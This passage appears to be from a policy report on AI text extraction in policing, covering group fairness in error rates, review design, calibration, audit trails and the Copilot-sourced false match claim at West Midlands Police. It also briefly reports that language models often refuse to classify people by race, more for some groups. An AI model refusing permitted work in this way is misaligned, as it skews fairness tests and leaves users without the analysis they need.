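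Even when every name is recognized correctly, software that matches people across reports can make more errors for some groups than for others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) lists differences in name order and missing family names among the things that confuse such software. Matching by name alone would also produce more false matches in communities where more people share the same name. Among 1,000 people, there are 500 pairs of different people with the same name if each full name is shared by two people, and 4,500 pairs, nine times as many, if each is shared by ten.

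### Which errors to make equal

A police force that wants its software to treat groups equally has to decide whether that means equal recall, equal precision or an equal *false-link rate*, the share of unconnected pairs that the software wrongly connects. It usually cannot have all three, as an invented example with links between people and weapons shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible links | 10,000 | 10,000 |
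| True links | 1,000 | 200 |
| True links found, at a recall of 0.90 | 900 | 180 |
| False links, at a rate of 2% | 180 | 196 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The software treats both groups the same by two of the measures, yet more than half of the weapon links for group B are false. The reason is that a smaller share of the possible links is true. If π is that share, R is recall and F is the false-link rate, then:

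Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When R and F are equal for both groups but π is not, precision must differ unless F is zero. For group B to reach a precision of 0.83 at the same recall, the software could make only 36 false links, a rate of about 0.4%, and the two groups' false-link rates would no longer be equal.

Police practice can cause the difference in π. If officers stop members of group B on weaker suspicion, more of the reports about them will mention a knife when nobody had one. The software's records about group B will then be less reliable, even though the software applies the same standard to everyone.

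For links to weapons and violence, the false-link rate should probably come first, because it measures the risk to people with no real connection to the weapon. A false link can lead to a stop or an entry in a gang database. The force should still publish precision for each group, since analysts need to know how likely a link is to be true. For information that could clear someone, such as "No knife found" or Male 1's arrival time, equal recall matters most, because the harm comes from leaving it out.

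None of these measures reflects how often police write about each group. If group B appears in four times as many reports per resident as group A, it will have about four times as many false links per resident, even if the false-link rate per possible link is the same for both groups. A force should therefore also report false links per 1,000 residents in each group. Better software can reduce that figure, but it cannot change how often police write about each group.

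### How many examples a comparison needs

Small samples can make unequal software look fair. Suppose recall is really 0.90 for one group and 0.85 for another. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The usual approximation for the number of true mentions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

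The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 mentions per group, the test would miss this difference about four times in five.

If one report in 20 involves a weapon, a random sample would need about 13,600 reports for each group to include 680 true mentions. For a group that appears in 5% of reports, the force would have to draw from about 272,000 reports. A weighted sample like the one in the Texas crash study would reduce the work if it also included extra reports about smaller groups.

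Mentions in the same report also tend to share errors, so each adds less information than a mention in a new report. If every report had five mentions and the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the tester would need 1.8 times as many mentions, or about 1,230 per group. Larger gaps need much less data to detect, so it makes sense for a force to look for those first. About 100 mentions per group would be enough to tell 0.90 from 0.75. Counterfactual tests also need fewer texts because each report serves as its own comparison. This let Relins and colleagues detect shifts of two or three points with 100 original texts.

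### When ethnicity is missing or unreliable

To compare groups, a tester has to know who belongs to which. A police record may state a person's group as that person described it, as an officer perceived it, or not at all. Walia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the longer, unredacted narratives they examined explicitly mentioned anyone's race or ethnicity. They took arrestees' race from the reports and acknowledge that it may differ from how those people identify themselves. A test limited to people whose race the officer recorded leaves out everyone else, and the software may perform differently on them.

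Guessing people's ethnicity from their names is possible but risky. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), language models identified American voters' self-reported race with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard method based on surname and neighbourhood. The standard method tended to misclassify members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as White.

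Errors like these usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and recall is 0.90 for one and 0.80 for the other. If 15% of the people in each carry the other group's label, the test will show 0.885 and 0.815, so a gap of ten points becomes seven. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) also points out that language models often refuse to classify people by race. If they refuse more often for particular groups or difficult names, the people left in the test no longer represent everyone, and correcting for the average labelling error does not fix this. The names a model cannot classify may well be the ones that extraction software misses.

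The law also limits what police may collect. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, EU police may process data that reveals ethnic origin only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and usually only where a law authorises it. British law sets a similar test. The AI Act gives wider permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, but under strict conditions. Yet British forces also have a duty to look for bias. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

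German crime statistics record nationality, not ethnicity, so a German force may have little data for comparing error rates between ethnic groups. It can still insert names from different backgrounds into otherwise identical invented reports and compare the errors, which requires no sensitive data about real people. If a force uses ethnicity data about real people, it should keep that data separate from the intelligence records, so that a label guessed for a fairness test never appears on an intelligence chart.

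### Corrections and police guidance

Once the software is in use, analysts' corrections provide a steady supply of data, but a force can easily misread them. Suppose 10% of links are wrong for both groups A and B, and analysts correct 80% of the errors for group A but 40% for group B. The software then looks better for group B, because analysts have corrected 4% of that group's links, compared with 8% of group A's. But 6% of group B's links remain wrong, compared with 2% of group A's.

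The force therefore also needs a random sample of links that analysts left unchanged, checked by people who have not seen the analysts' decisions. It should also count corrections that introduced errors. If analysts delete a doubtful weapon link for one group but keep an equally doubtful one for another, the review is biased, and retraining the model on those corrections would build the same bias into it.

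Police guidance supports regular checking. Europol's Innovation Lab published the guide *AI bias in law enforcement* in June 2025 (Centro de Documentación Europea de la Universidad de Almería, *Understanding and mitigating bias to harness AI responsibly*, 2025). According to Gibbons's *Europol calls for regular training, testing of models and consistent frameworks*, the guide calls for more staff training, routine model reviews involving several kinds of stakeholder, and more consistent frameworks. In Britain, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office joined the research project PROBabLE Futures in November 2025 for a workshop on evaluating language models for policing.

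Someone who can act on the results also has to review them. West Midlands Police has had a data ethics committee since 2019, with members from universities, policing and the public. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) found that such a committee can improve police AI if it has a clear role, real community representation and support from senior officers. But the West Midlands committee only advises, and it has no budget or powers of its own. Before it has any results to defend, a force that relies on such a committee should agree how large a gap in errors between groups would stop the software from going into use.

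## Organising human review

A police force can use testing to estimate how many errors to expect, overall and for each group. Someone then has to find and correct those errors in individual records. European law requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but a force could nominally meet that duty with a reviewer who approves everything on the screen.

To overrule the software, a reviewer needs the source text, time to read it, the competence to interpret it, the authority to change the record and a reason to look. In the Mill Street case, the merged record links Male 1 to a knife, and only the log shows that the caller was unsure and was talking about the taller man. An officer can read the log in ten seconds, so checking fifty records is easy, but checking fifty thousand takes about 140 hours. A competent reviewer knows police shorthand and knows that this software tends to merge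 people. An analyst who must ask the detective in charge before deleting a link that supports the detective's theory has little authority, even if the organisation chart suggests otherwise. A reason to look is probably the hardest to supply, because a wrong record looks the same as a correct one.

### The prototype's editing screen

Maoro and Geierhos built a web page that shows one report at a time. It displays the predicted crime types, the full text with its spans in colour, a graph of the links, the report's metadata and a map. Clicking on a span opens a panel with its links and, for a place or time, the location or date that the software worked out. When the reviewer points at a dot in the graph, the page highlights the matching words in the text. The page's best feature is that the reviewer can always check the source text.

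The reviewer can switch a crime type on or off and add or remove spans and links. To add a link, the reviewer selects two dots, and the page offers only the relationships that the labelling scheme allows. This prevents nonsensical links, but it also blocks true ones that the scheme doesn't include, such as one between a knife and the bench it was under.

The confidence scores beside the crime types come from a sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Maoro and Geierhos report no test of whether predictions scored at 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. They describe no scores for links, so a reviewer looking at forty links has no indication of which are more likely to be wrong.

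The reviewer has to correct the spans before the links, because the system predicts the links again when a span changes. A reviewer who notices a missing span after correcting thirty links would apparently have to check the links again. This keeps the data consistent, but it gives a tired reviewer a motive to leave the span out.

With the Mill Street log, a careful reviewer might proceed like this:

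1. Compare the spans with the log. All 19 are right, so nothing looks wrong yet.
2. Request the links and view the graph with merging switched on. Male 1 now has a black jacket, a knife, the description "taller" and an arrival time of 2330.
3. Point at the knife and read the words around the highlight: "Caller thinks the taller male had a knife. No knife found."
4. Switch merging off. The men become separate dots, and the false arrow between "the taller male" and "Male 1" becomes visible.
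5. Delete that arrow, and check for a longer route that joins the same two men through "one", the man the caller saw in a black jacket.
6. Switch merging back on and confirm that the knife is no longer attached to Male 1.

The link between the taller male and the knife stays recorded as fact, because the scheme cannot record a suspicion. Step 3 is the weak point, because a reviewer who has no doubts about the knife has no reason to point at it. The software could prompt the reviewer by listing every merge that links a person to a weapon they were not linked to before. This would take little programming, because the graph already holds the links in both forms.

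Maoro and Geierhos ran no user study, leaving how investigators use the page to future research. Nobody has therefore measured how many errors reviewers find with it, how long the review takes, or how many correct links reviewers delete by mistake.

### How officers respond to a machine's answer

The usual worry about reviewers is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Just like I thought*, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendation agreed with the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explanations made no detectable difference to trust.

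This is better than blind obedience, because an officer with sound instincts will resist a bad recommendation. But it makes review weakest where the software and the officer make the same mistake. An officer who spoke to Male 1 and found him evasive might well take the false knife link as confirmation. For links to weapons and violence, the reviewer should preferably be someone with no theory about the case.

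Other experiments also suggest that people do not always show automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. That pattern did not appear among civil servants, whom the researchers tested shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert, in which case that alertness may fade.

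A larger and newer experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a security setting. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If the same holds for police staff, a half-day introduction to the software could leave them worse at reviewing its output than no training. However, the participants were members of the public, and none of these three studies asked anyone to check an extracted record against a report.

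Investigators tend to ask for explanations. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 investigators from three teams at one British agency about a tool in development. Participants wanted a summary of the reasons for each output, a confidence score, and the option to make decisions manually. One preferred a tool that indicated when its output was uncertain. Another would accept longer processing for better accuracy.

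These are the investigators' wishes, and the Dutch result is a reason not to treat them as evidence of what works. The investigators thought that justifications would increase their trust, but a force needs reviewers to trust correct outputs and distrust wrong ones. The British study is also limited because the interviewers could only take notes and a senior manager had chosen which teams to invite. The German prototype never asks users to justify a change, but one participant in the British study was happy to take the time to explain a correction. Asking for a reason when a change affects a weapon link may therefore be less of a burden than Maoro and Geierhos feared.

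### Confirming, choosing or judging first

A police force can also offer the reviewer several answers to choose from, as Almada proposed, rather than asking them only to accept or reject one. A stricter option is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has given their own.

| Reviewer's task | Question about the Mill Street log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | "Male 1 had a knife. Accept or reject?" | The reviewer can answer without opening the log |
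| Choose | "Whom did the caller suspect of having a knife: the taller male, the other male, or is it unclear?" | The correct answer has to be among the options |
| Judge first | "What does the log say about a knife, and who says it?" | Slow, and open to the reviewer's own bias |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared designs of this kind in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Two of the British investigators named ease of use as the most important quality in a tool, so a force that lets its staff choose the screen they like best may get the one that helps them catch the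 fewest errors.

When reviewers choose from a list, the order of the answers should vary, because reviewers soon start simply confirming the software's preferred answer if it always comes first. Judging first, before seeing the software's answer, is the strongest protection against the software's influence, but it does not correct a belief the reviewer already holds. It also roughly doubles the work, since the reviewer has to produce an answer and then compare it with the software's. It would be sensible to have reviewers judge first for links to weapons and violence and for a small random sample of everything else, and to let staff confirm street names.

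### How much there is to read

The amount of work depends heavily on how rare the software's target is. Suppose a force has 10,000 reports and 3% of them describe something relevant, such as a threat with a weapon. The software has a *sensitivity* (or recall) of 95% and a *specificity* of 93%, meaning it correctly leaves 93% of the irrelevant reports unflagged.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
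|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 679 | 964 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,021 | 9,036 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 964 flagged reports, 285 are relevant, a precision of about 30%. Precision is low even though the software seems accurate by both measures, because irrelevant reports are so much more common. If only 1% of reports were relevant, precision would fall to 12%. With 3% still relevant, raising specificity to 99% would lift precision to 75%, so a developer who wants to reduce reviewers' workload should usually work on false alarms before misses.

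Reading the 964 reports takes about 48 hours at three minutes each, which is manageable. But reviewers make mistakes. If they let through one false alarm in ten and keep every true one, the resulting list has 353 reports, of which 19% are wrong. If they let through three in ten, it has 489, of which 42% are wrong. A force needs to know how often its own reviewers let false alarms through. One way to measure this is to add deliberately false links to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, provided that the planted links can never reach the real database.

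Some designs deliberately add to the load. Nowack and colleagues trained several models for the same type of prediction to avoid missing positive cases. If two models with the figures above made independent errors, and the system flagged every report that either model flagged, it would miss about one relevant report instead of 15, but false alarms would rise from 679 to about 1,310. One of the investigators had already complained that an earlier tool produced "a lot of false positives".

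All this concerns one yes-or-no question per report, whereas the German press releases contain about 38 links each. At that rate, 10,000 similar reports would contain about 380,000 links. The median time in the Texas crash study was 7.4 seconds per question, for much simpler questions. Even at that speed, checking every link would take about 780 hours. Full review is therefore realistic for a single investigation but hardly for an archive, so the force has to decide which links a person will check.

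### Calibration and the review budget

The obvious method is to send the doubtful outputs to a person and accept the rest. It works only if the software's scores are *calibrated*, which means that they match how often it is right. Of the links it scores at 0.80, about 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, a tester groups the answers by score and compares each score with the share of those answers that were right:

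Calibration error = Σ (share of answers with score *v*) × |*v* − share of those that are true|

In their Texas crash study of September 2026, Rafe and Das checked Jev's probabilities against the same 2,416 blind human judgements they had used to calculate its F1 of 0.908. Despite that good score, the probabilities were too high. They averaged 4.8%, although only 2.7% of the possible factors were present, so adding them up to estimate a total would have overcounted by about 80%. Jev's calibration error was 0.0231.

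The researchers then applied *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to examples that people have labelled:

Corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))))

For Jev across all factors, *a* was −0.82 and *b* was 1.63. The correction changes a stated probability of 0.30 to about 0.10, and 0.90 to about 0.94. Rafe and Das repeatedly fitted the correction on half of the narratives and measured it on the other half, so that they did not test it on the examples that had produced it. The calibration error fell by a factor of 3.3, to 0.0069. The correction is useful when a force wants to set a probability cutoff below which reviewers stop reading. It does not change the order of the records, so a reviewer who simply starts at the top of the list gains nothing from it.

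Buying a more accurate model does not necessarily improve calibration. Claude Fable 5.1 made the fewest errors in the study, but its calibration error of 0.0282 was worse than Jev's. GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate than Claude but had a calibration error of 0.0027. Jev also never gave a probability below 0.01, so it overestimates events rarer than one in 100. If one report in 1,000 involved a firearm, Jev's probabilities across 10,000 reports would add up to at least 100 reports involving firearms, when the true number was ten.

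Once the scores are sound, a force can work out how much its staff have to read. Rafe and Das define a *review budget* over the flagged records only:

Review budget = 1 − largest share of flags that staff can accept unread at the target precision

The restriction to flags is deliberate. With 3% prevalence, a program that never flags anything is right 97% of the time, so a target of 95% accuracy over all records would require no reading and find nothing. At a target precision of 90%, the budget for all factors together was 0.8% of flags. That figure hides very large differences between the factors:

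| Factor in the narrative | Precision | Recall | Flags to read for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Medical episode | 0.78 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Deliberate act | 0.33 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Wrong-way driving | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Vehicle defect | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |

A police force could use the method but should set its own numbers. Rafe and Das warn that their correction would fail where the factors are more or less common than in their data, and a force's weapon reports might be far more frequent on a Saturday night than on a Monday morning. The 90% target comes from road safety, where the output is a statistic, and it allows one in ten unread flags to be false. For links between named people and weapons, a force may reasonably decide that somebody has to read every flag.

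### What checking the flags leaves out

The review budget for vehicle defects is zero because nearly every flag is correct, but the model missed almost half of the defects. In 10,000 narratives with the same share of defects, it would miss about 180, and a reviewer who followed the budget exactly would open none of those narratives. Rafe and Das define the budget on the assumption that nobody reviews the records a model rejects.

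That may be acceptable in crash statistics, where a force can estimate the misses and adjust the total. In an investigation, a missed record may be the one that clears somebody. If the software fails to extract Male 1's statement that he arrived at 2330, the reviewer has no flag to check and sees what looks like a complete record of a man with a knife.

Randomly checking unflagged reports is an inefficient way to find relevant ones that the software missed. In the example of 10,000 reports, the software left 9,036 unflagged, of which 15 are relevant. A reviewer who reads 300 of the unflagged reports at random has about a 40% chance of finding any of the 15, and needs to read around 1,640 for a 95% chance. Reviewers are more likely to find missed reports among those that scored just below the threshold, or that a keyword search or a second model would have flagged. A small random sample is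 still necessary because a model can score a relevant report far below the threshold.

Before approving a link between a person and a weapon in a flagged report, the reviewer should read the whole report and look for anything that contradicts the link. The screen should have a separate prompt for this, because checking whether the highlighted words support the link is a different task.

### The match that never took place

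In a well-documented case at West Midlands Police, several layers of people missed a false machine output. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and other bodies, advised against giving tickets to visiting supporters. After public criticism, the group asked the police to set out their information in writing. The police report for a meeting on 24 October falsely stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

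There was no such match. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter with the preliminary views of the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Cooke (2026) reports that the chief constable told inspectors the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them that the statement came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told Parliament in December that the source was "social media scraping", and in January that it was a Google search. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he then wrote to confirm that it was Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the Copilot search.

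The invented match did not cause the original advice, which came eight days before the report. But Copilot's influence may have started earlier. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. The force included some of this material in a letter it sent to the advisory group on 10 October. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but thought these errors would have been in the commanders' minds.

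Several checks could have stopped the false statements, and each failed in its own way.

- *The intelligence unit.* Some of the material never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated what it relied on.
- *The author and senior officers.* The officer in charge of planning wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. A published fixture list would have exposed the West Ham match in a minute or two.
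- *The original sources.* The force held official Dutch reports that contradicted some of its claims. It had also spoken to Dutch commanders, but nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.
- *The advisory group.* The Home Affairs Committee found that the group had not challenged the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.
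- *Rules on software.* Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and staff did not at first disclose it to senior officers. A reviewer who does not know that a machine wrote a sentence has no particular reason to doubt it.

One of the errors closely resembles the one in the Mill Street graph, because the police report kept the event but swapped the people. It described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into a canal by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke does not say whether Copilot was responsible for that claim, and other errors clearly had human causes. For example, the report said the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders said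 they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

Both inquiries identified confirmation bias. The force had come to see the supporters as unusually dangerous and accepted information that fitted that view. Selten and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment. The inquiries' findings also suggest that more signatures would not have helped much, since everyone who signed shared the same view. The process lacked a person outside the planning team who had the sources, enough authority to hold the report back, and instructions to look for evidence against it.

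In August 2026, the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it had notified the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff that it was investigating their conduct (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has made no findings against any of them, and such notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

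### Allegations against a Derbyshire detective

A more recent investigation concerns the reviewer's own reasoning. *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (TechSpot, 23 October 2026), which relies on the BBC, reports that the same watchdog is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly entered sensitive case details into Copilot and used it to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, provided officers kept operational and personal data out of it. It referred the matter to the watchdog in June 2026 after an internal review, and the investigation began in August. There is no finding against the detective.

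In June, Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) had reported a criminal investigation into whether an officer in the same force used AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force did not name that officer, and TechSpot does not connect the two investigations.

Whatever the outcome, the allegations point to a gap in any review procedure that relies on written reasons, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot to explain why a link is correct and paste in the answer. The result will probably read better than what a hurried officer would write. A force that asks for reasons should therefore ask for something a supervisor can check quickly against the report, such as the sentence that supports the link and any sentence that counts against it. For the Mill Street knife, a reviewer would have to copy out "Caller thinks the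 taller male had a knife" and "No knife found", and would almost certainly notice that neither sentence mentions Male 1.

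## Keeping records that an auditor can follow

When a reviewer copies out the sentence that supports a link, the software has to store that sentence where somebody else can find it. An auditor may arrive a year later, after the analyst has changed jobs and the force has replaced the model. For any item of data, the auditor must be able to work out which words it came from, which model and settings produced it, who changed it, and who used it and for what purpose.

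One demand in Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* is "If you can't audit it, you can't use it", which would require every police system to produce a traceable record of how decisions were reached. A force can meet this demand if a history of each output is enough, but not yet if the record must also explain a language model's internal reasoning.

### The record behind one link

Suppose a police force runs a generative model on its own computers, and the model links the knife in the Mill Street log to the taller man. A full record might look like this, though the details are invented.

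| Field | Entry for the knife link |
|---|---|
| Report version | Mill Street log, version 2, saved on Sunday 8 March 2026 at 23:52, with a fingerprint of the text |
| Character positions | "male", 114–117; "knife", 125–129 |
| Source grade | Caller, 2A |
| Hedge or negation | "thinks", 96–101; "No knife found", 132–145 |
| Model version | Build 3.2, with a fingerprint of its files |
| Prompt and settings | Instruction set 12, in full; temperature 0 |
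| Output and score | "taller male: knife", exactly as the model wrote it; 0.81, not calibrated |
| Reviewer | Analyst 27 accepted the link on 9 March at 09:14, after four seconds, without opening the log |
| Correction | On 12 March, analyst 31 changed it to "caller suspected a knife; none found". Reason: "Caller thinks" |
| Onward use | Patrol briefing on 10 March, read by 14 officers; no stop recorded |

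The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code calculated from the text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The hash matters because character positions are meaningless without the exact text they refer to. If a cleaning program deleted "Sun 2310." and the space after it, every later character would move ten places earlier. Positions 125–129 would then hold the word "knife" from "No knife found". The screen would still highlight "knife", so a hurried auditor might never notice it was the wrong one.

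Together, the last two rows show that Analyst 31 corrected the link two days after the briefing. The database is now right, but 14 officers may still believe that the taller man was armed. The force can identify whom to inform only from the onward-use field.

That field also needs to record the purpose of access. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mathlouti en Van der Werf (beiden D66)* (2026), a set of questions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, concerns a news report that about 1,700 police staff had looked at the file on one death. A log of names and times can produce that count, but it cannot show which detectives needed the file and which colleagues were just curious. British law no longer requires staff to log a reason.

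### Versions in the German prototype

Maoro and Geierhos store each report with separate lists of annotations for crime types, spans and links. Each list can hold several versions, and every set of links belongs to one version of the spans. A link is a label that joins two spans, so removing either span leaves the link incomplete.

Suppose an analyst removes the second "knife" from the Mill Street spans because officers found no such object. The system keeps the original 19 spans with their links and creates a new version with 18 spans. The analyst then has the model predict the links again, from 153 possible pairs instead of 171. An auditor can compare the two versions to see what the analyst changed.

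This arrangement prevents broken links, but it can bring back old errors. If the analyst had already deleted the false link between the taller male and Male 1, that deletion applies only to the earlier version. Neither the text nor the positions of the two spans have changed, so the model will normally create the same false link again. The software could avoid this by carrying forward people's decisions about pairs whose spans are unchanged.

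The history may also have gaps. Editing the spans is guaranteed to create a new version only if links already exist, so an earlier edit could overwrite the model's first answer. Users can also remove a whole version, and removing a version of the spans removes the links that depend on it. A user tidying up could therefore erase the evidence that the software connected Male 1 to a knife, unless the separate usage logs preserved it. In a police system, removing a version should hide it from analysts but keep it visible to auditors.

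### A common format for provenance

The prototype's versions cover changes inside one program, but a record may pass through several programs that transcribe audio, draft the report, extract the data and draw the chart. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, the PROBabLE Futures researchers want new research into this "chaining of AI systems". An auditor who follows such a chain needs each program to log its step in a format that the others can read.

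PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides one. It describes *entities* (things such as a log or a link), *activities* (such as an extraction run) and *agents* (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The history of the knife link would include these statements:

- used(extraction, log version 2)
- wasGeneratedBy(link 1, extraction)
- wasAssociatedWith(extraction, model build 3.2)
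- wasInvalidatedBy(link 1, review)
- wasGeneratedBy(link 2, review)
- wasDerivedFrom(link 2, link 1)
- wasAssociatedWith(review, analyst 31)

An auditor can trace link 2 back to the log, and from there to a body-camera recording if another supplier's software has documented that step too. The prototype's rule about links and spans is a special case of derivation. PROV adds a way to record the people and programs responsible, and to connect one system's records to another's.

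PROV has no standard fields for source grades, hedges or character positions. A force would have to define these itself, and forces that exchange records would have to agree on the definitions. A valid PROV record can also be false. For example, if an analyst approves forty links under a colleague's login, the record will name the wrong person.

### Why the force has to keep the output itself

Running a generative model again may not reproduce its output, so storing only the prompt and the model version saves space but may leave an auditor without the original output. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software often picks among the likely ones at random. This is one reason why Relins and Birks got different answers from repeated runs on the same dispatch logs. Storing the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, helps only if the auditor has matching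 software and hardware.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Small differences can remain, because computers round numbers as they add them:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, and rounding can then make the total slightly different. If "had" and "allegedly" are almost equally probable as the next word, that small difference can determine which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The supplier may also update or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the run.

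The force therefore has to store the model's raw output, before another program edits it. Reruns are still useful for diagnosis. If the model links the knife to Male 1 in 19 of 20 reruns, the fault is systematic and probably affects other reports. If it does so only once, the original error was probably a fluke. But a correct answer on a rerun does not show that the original answer was correct. An encoder like the prototype's mostly avoids this problem, provided that the force has kept the model files.

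At two kilobytes per record, the 15 million or so links in an archive the size of the German one would take about 30 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the greater concern, because the audit store keeps every false accusation the software has ever produced. Analysts should not be able to search it, and the force should set a date for deleting its contents.

### Auditing a case, a system or an organisation

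The same records serve different inquiries, and each needs its own sample.

| Subject of the audit | Main question | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Did an extraction error contribute to what police did to this person? | Every record in the chain, back to the report and forward to each use |
| System performance | How often is the software wrong, and about whom? | A random sample of reports, including those that produced no output, plus extra reports of rare kinds |
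| The organisation's use | Do staff use the software for permitted purposes and carry out the promised checks? | A random sample of searches, briefings and stops, with access logs, training records and interviews |

Complaints are a natural starting point for case audits but a poor measure of performance, because people do not complain about records they do not know exist. A sample of finished records would show errors such as the false knife link, but not omissions such as an arrival time that the software failed to extract.

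An auditor who only wants to find out whether abuse is common can check a fairly small sample of searches. If 5% of searches had no proper purpose, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. If 1% had no proper purpose, the auditor would need to check 299 for the same chance. In practice, judging why each search was made is harder than checking enough of them, which is another reason to record the purpose at the time.

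A good result in one audit is little evidence of a good result in the others. West Midlands Police could have commissioned an excellent accuracy test of Copilot and still used it without authorisation to describe a football match that never took place.

### What a low correction rate can mean

Logs make it easy to count corrections, and a manager may be tempted to treat a low count as proof of accuracy. If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, then:

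Correction rate = share of links that are wrong × share of wrong links that reviewers catch

A force would see a correction rate of 2% if 2% of links were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or if 20% were wrong and reviewers caught one in ten. The rate can also stay low when the labelling scheme has no way to record the right answer, because reviewers may then leave a wrong link uncorrected.

An auditor can plant false links, called *seeded errors*, to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers corrected 200 of the software's 10,000 links and caught 25 of 100 planted ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, reviewers caught a quarter of them, so the software made about 200 / 0.25 = 800 errors, and about 600 remain. With only 100 planted links the estimate is rough, and the software could plausibly have made anywhere from about 580 to 1,140 errors.

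Planted errors may well be easier to spot than real ones, so the auditor also needs *blind second readings*, in which another person judges a random sample of accepted links without seeing the first decision. Based on the figures above, we would expect about 6% of the accepted links to be wrong, or 18 in a sample of 300. If the second reader finds 45 wrong links, the planted errors were too easy to spot.

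Two independent readings of the same reports can also give an estimate of the errors that both readers missed:

Estimated errors = errors found by reader 1 × errors found by reader 2 / errors found by both

If one reader finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together the readers have found 70, so about 30 remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everybody to find, such as those involving shorthand that neither reader knows.

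### Public registers and ethics committees

People outside the force cannot run such tests unless they know that the software exists. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has several police entries that concern free text. One of them, *Text classification for undermining themes*, describes models used since December 2023 to identify police records about "undermining", the Dutch term for organised crime that infiltrates legitimate business and government. The results help organise officers' work. The entry's impact assessment field was still empty in May 2026.

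Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes a classifier that searches the free text of police records for sextortion, and gives the region and dates of its training data. A third describes a model that finds words with similar uses, excluding any word that appears fewer than 15 times in the police system. That entry makes users responsible for being "legally and ethically aware" when they write a query, which is a weak safeguard.

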